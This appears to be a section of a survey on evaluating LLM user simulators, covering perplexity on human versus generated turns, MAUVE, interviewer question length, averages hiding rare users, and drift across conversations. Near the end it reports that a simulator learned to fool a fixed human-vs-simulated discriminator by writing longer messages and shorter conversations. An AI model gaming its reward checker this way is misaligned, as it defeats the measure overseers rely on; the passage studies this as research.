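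### Scoring human and generated turns with the same model

Perplexity on human text measures how well a simulator predicts what people say, but it does not measure the text the simulator writes. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (September 2026) therefore also reports the perplexity of the simulator's own turns. The same model scores both the human and the simulated text, so tokenization cannot explain a difference between their perplexities.

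If a simulator matched people exactly, the two perplexities would be equal. In the earlier example of "I don't know", the matching model scores 9.2 on both kinds of text. The bland model scores 25.9 on human replies but far lower on its own:

$$\exp(-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.01)\approx 1.7$$

A simulator with low perplexity on its own text and high perplexity on human text assigns most of its probability to a narrow range of replies that people often don't give.

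The researchers compared base models, trained only to predict text, with versions that companies had trained further as assistants. The last column gives MAUVE, which turns human and generated replies into vectors and measures how much the two sets overlap. A score of 1 means they are indistinguishable.

| Model | Reddit: human text | Reddit: own text | WildChat: human text | WildChat: own text | WildChat: MAUVE |
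|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-14B, assistant | 86.0 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, assistant | 32.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 3.6 | 9.0 | 0.97 |
| Mistral-24B, assistant | 13.4 | 10.4 | 4.1 | 7.0 | 0.62 |

The two Qwen assistants clearly show the pattern of the bland model. On Reddit, Qwen3-14B's perplexity was 86.0 on human comments and 3.3 on its own. Its replies to the same context also overlapped with one another far more than its base model's replies did. Format may account for part of the 86.0, because this version normally writes out its reasoning before it replies, while human comments start directly with the reply.

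The diagnostic is less clear on WildChat. A perfect simulator would have equal perplexity on its own turns and human ones, but the base models had higher perplexity on their own, 2.5 times as high for Mistral. Mistral's assistant version had a perplexity on human text close to the base model's and no unusually low perplexity on its own text, yet its MAUVE was only 0.62. Low perplexity on a simulator's own text combined with high perplexity on human text is therefore a useful warning sign, but the absence of this pattern doesn't show that the simulator writes like people.

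In the persona study, Llama-3.1-8B, a base model with no special training on user turns, had a perplexity of 4.33 on WildChat, the same as UserLM-8b. Naous and colleagues had measured 98.29 for the similar Llama3-8b-Base, or 48.13 when the model was given the intent. The two studies used different prompts. The persona study also scored only the last user turn of each conversation, while Naous and colleagues included opening turns, where UserLM's lead was largest. Some of UserLM's overall lead in their results may therefore come from opening turns and from a prompt format that suited the base model badly, rather than from better prediction throughout a conversation.

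Researchers cannot compute perplexity in the usual way for tandem systems, one of the study's most promising kinds of simulator. In these systems, a base model writes several candidate turns and an assistant model chooses one without changing it, so the probability of a given turn depends on every set of candidates the base model might have written. In task-oriented conversations, a tandem system came closest to people in the order of its actions, such as making requests and giving information. The researchers could measure this from its output alone.

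### Interviewers and the length of their questions

In *YIELD*, De Lima and Yang (2026) paired perplexity with a much simpler measure, turn length. They collected 2,281 transcripts in which one side tries to get information from the other, such as oral histories and US Supreme Court hearings. Models read five turns and then produced the interviewer's next one. The table compares Llama-3.1-8B given only instructions with the same model after fine-tuning on the transcripts. Lengths are in tokens.

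| Type of conversation | Perplexity, instructions only | Perplexity, fine-tuned | Length, instructions only | Length, fine-tuned | Length, real interviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic interviews | 46.9 | 10.9 | 39.5 | 11.2 | 16.9 |
| Journalism | 29.3 | 13.0 | 49.1 | 12.2 | 20.1 |
| Court hearings | 22.6 | 10.9 | 53.0 | 29.1 | 38.9 |
| Oral history | 30.4 | 11.0 | 42.9 | 11.6 | 18.9 |

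Fine-tuning improved both measures, but the fine-tuned model's questions were now 25% to 39% too short. Decoding may be the cause, as it was for BlenderBot's short replies. In both cases, the problem could not be detected from perplexity.

Another version of the model learned more from questions that had drawn new names and facts from the respondent. In all four types of conversation, its perplexity was slightly higher, at 11.3 to 13.2, but its questions were closer in length to the real ones. The same method did not consistently improve question length in other models.

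Crowdworkers also rated questions for 100 contexts on five qualities, such as how well they probed for information. Averaged over the five, the model with only instructions scored 4.19 out of 5, real interviewers 3.85 and the fine-tuned model 3.77. The fine-tuned model, with its far lower perplexity, is the better choice for imitating real interviewers, but the model with only instructions is better for producing questions that people rate highly.

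### Rare kinds of user

Even when imitation is the goal, an average can hide users whom a simulator imitates badly. Suppose that 95% of the tokens in a test set come from typical users and 5% from an unusual group, such as people who are still learning English. Simulator A has a perplexity of 5 on the typical users and 100 on the unusual group. Simulator B has 5.7 and 10. The pooled perplexities are

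$$5^{0.95}\times100^{0.05}=5.81,\qquad 5.7^{0.95}\times10^{0.05}=5.86$$

A developer would choose A by a small margin, although it is nearly useless for the unusual group. Pooling also gives less weight to people who write little.

Other studies suggest that simulators do miss much of the variety among users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between their behavior and the range of real users' behavior. The simulators lacked some habits of real users and added others that real users don't have. Combining two simulators with complementary strengths helped somewhat.

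*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) measured the ratio of the variation in one person's behavior to the variation between people. The ratio was about 0.29 for real users, so individuals were easy to tell apart. It was 0.7 to 0.87 for simulated users, so supposedly different people behaved much alike.

Neither result directly shows that a simulator with low perplexity has this fault, because both concern behavior rather than perplexity. Naous and colleagues tested UserLM on new users, but these came from the same countries as the training users, and they describe the model as simulating a broad, general audience. They suggest training separate simulators for particular groups. Reporting perplexity for each group would also reveal the difference between A and B, if the test set contains enough text from each group.

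### Drifting over a whole conversation

As with Meena's repetition, held-out perplexity can miss faults that build up over a conversation, because it scores each turn as a continuation of a real conversation. Suppose a simulator has a 5% chance of losing track of its task at each turn and never recovers. Scoring against real conversations would show a fault in one turn in 20, but about 40% of the simulator's own ten-turn conversations (1 − 0.95¹⁰) would go wrong.

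Some researchers score turns this way on purpose. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) gives a simulator the real conversation so that earlier differences can't affect the comparison of the next turn. This isolates the quality of a single turn but does not measure how differences build up. *TRACER* (2026) makes the related point that fitting individual responses in training does not explicitly constrain the course of the conversation.

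Conversation length gives some evidence of drift. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), human conversations averaged 4.31 turns. A simulator fine-tuned with a description of the whole scenario averaged 7.37, and one that had only instructions averaged 8.62. An explicit limit of four turns lowered the average to 4.45, but such a limit doesn't make the individual turns more natural.

The most direct evidence comes from UserLM's successor, *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026). In that study, simulators fine-tuned on user turns sounded fairly natural but often wandered or stopped before they had explained what they wanted. Common faults included repeating an earlier turn and switching to the assistant's role.

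Gul and colleagues still chose a starting point by held-out prediction, taking the fine-tuned version with the best validation loss. They then had it hold complete conversations with an assistant and rewarded it for covering the task, ending at the right time and sounding like a real user. A second network, trained to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones, scored the last quality. When this network stayed fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages and having shorter conversations, so the researchers retrained the network every 25 steps.

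They counted a conversation as valid if it had none of the basic faults, ended properly, covered at least 80% of the task and passed as human with at least one of three detectors. The earlier simulators had learned mainly by predicting real user turns, and the best of them produced valid conversations 14.1% of the time, compared with 46.2% for the new simulator, UserLM-2.0. The comparison favors UserLM-2.0 because the criteria closely resemble the rewards used to train it, but more than half of its conversations still failed.
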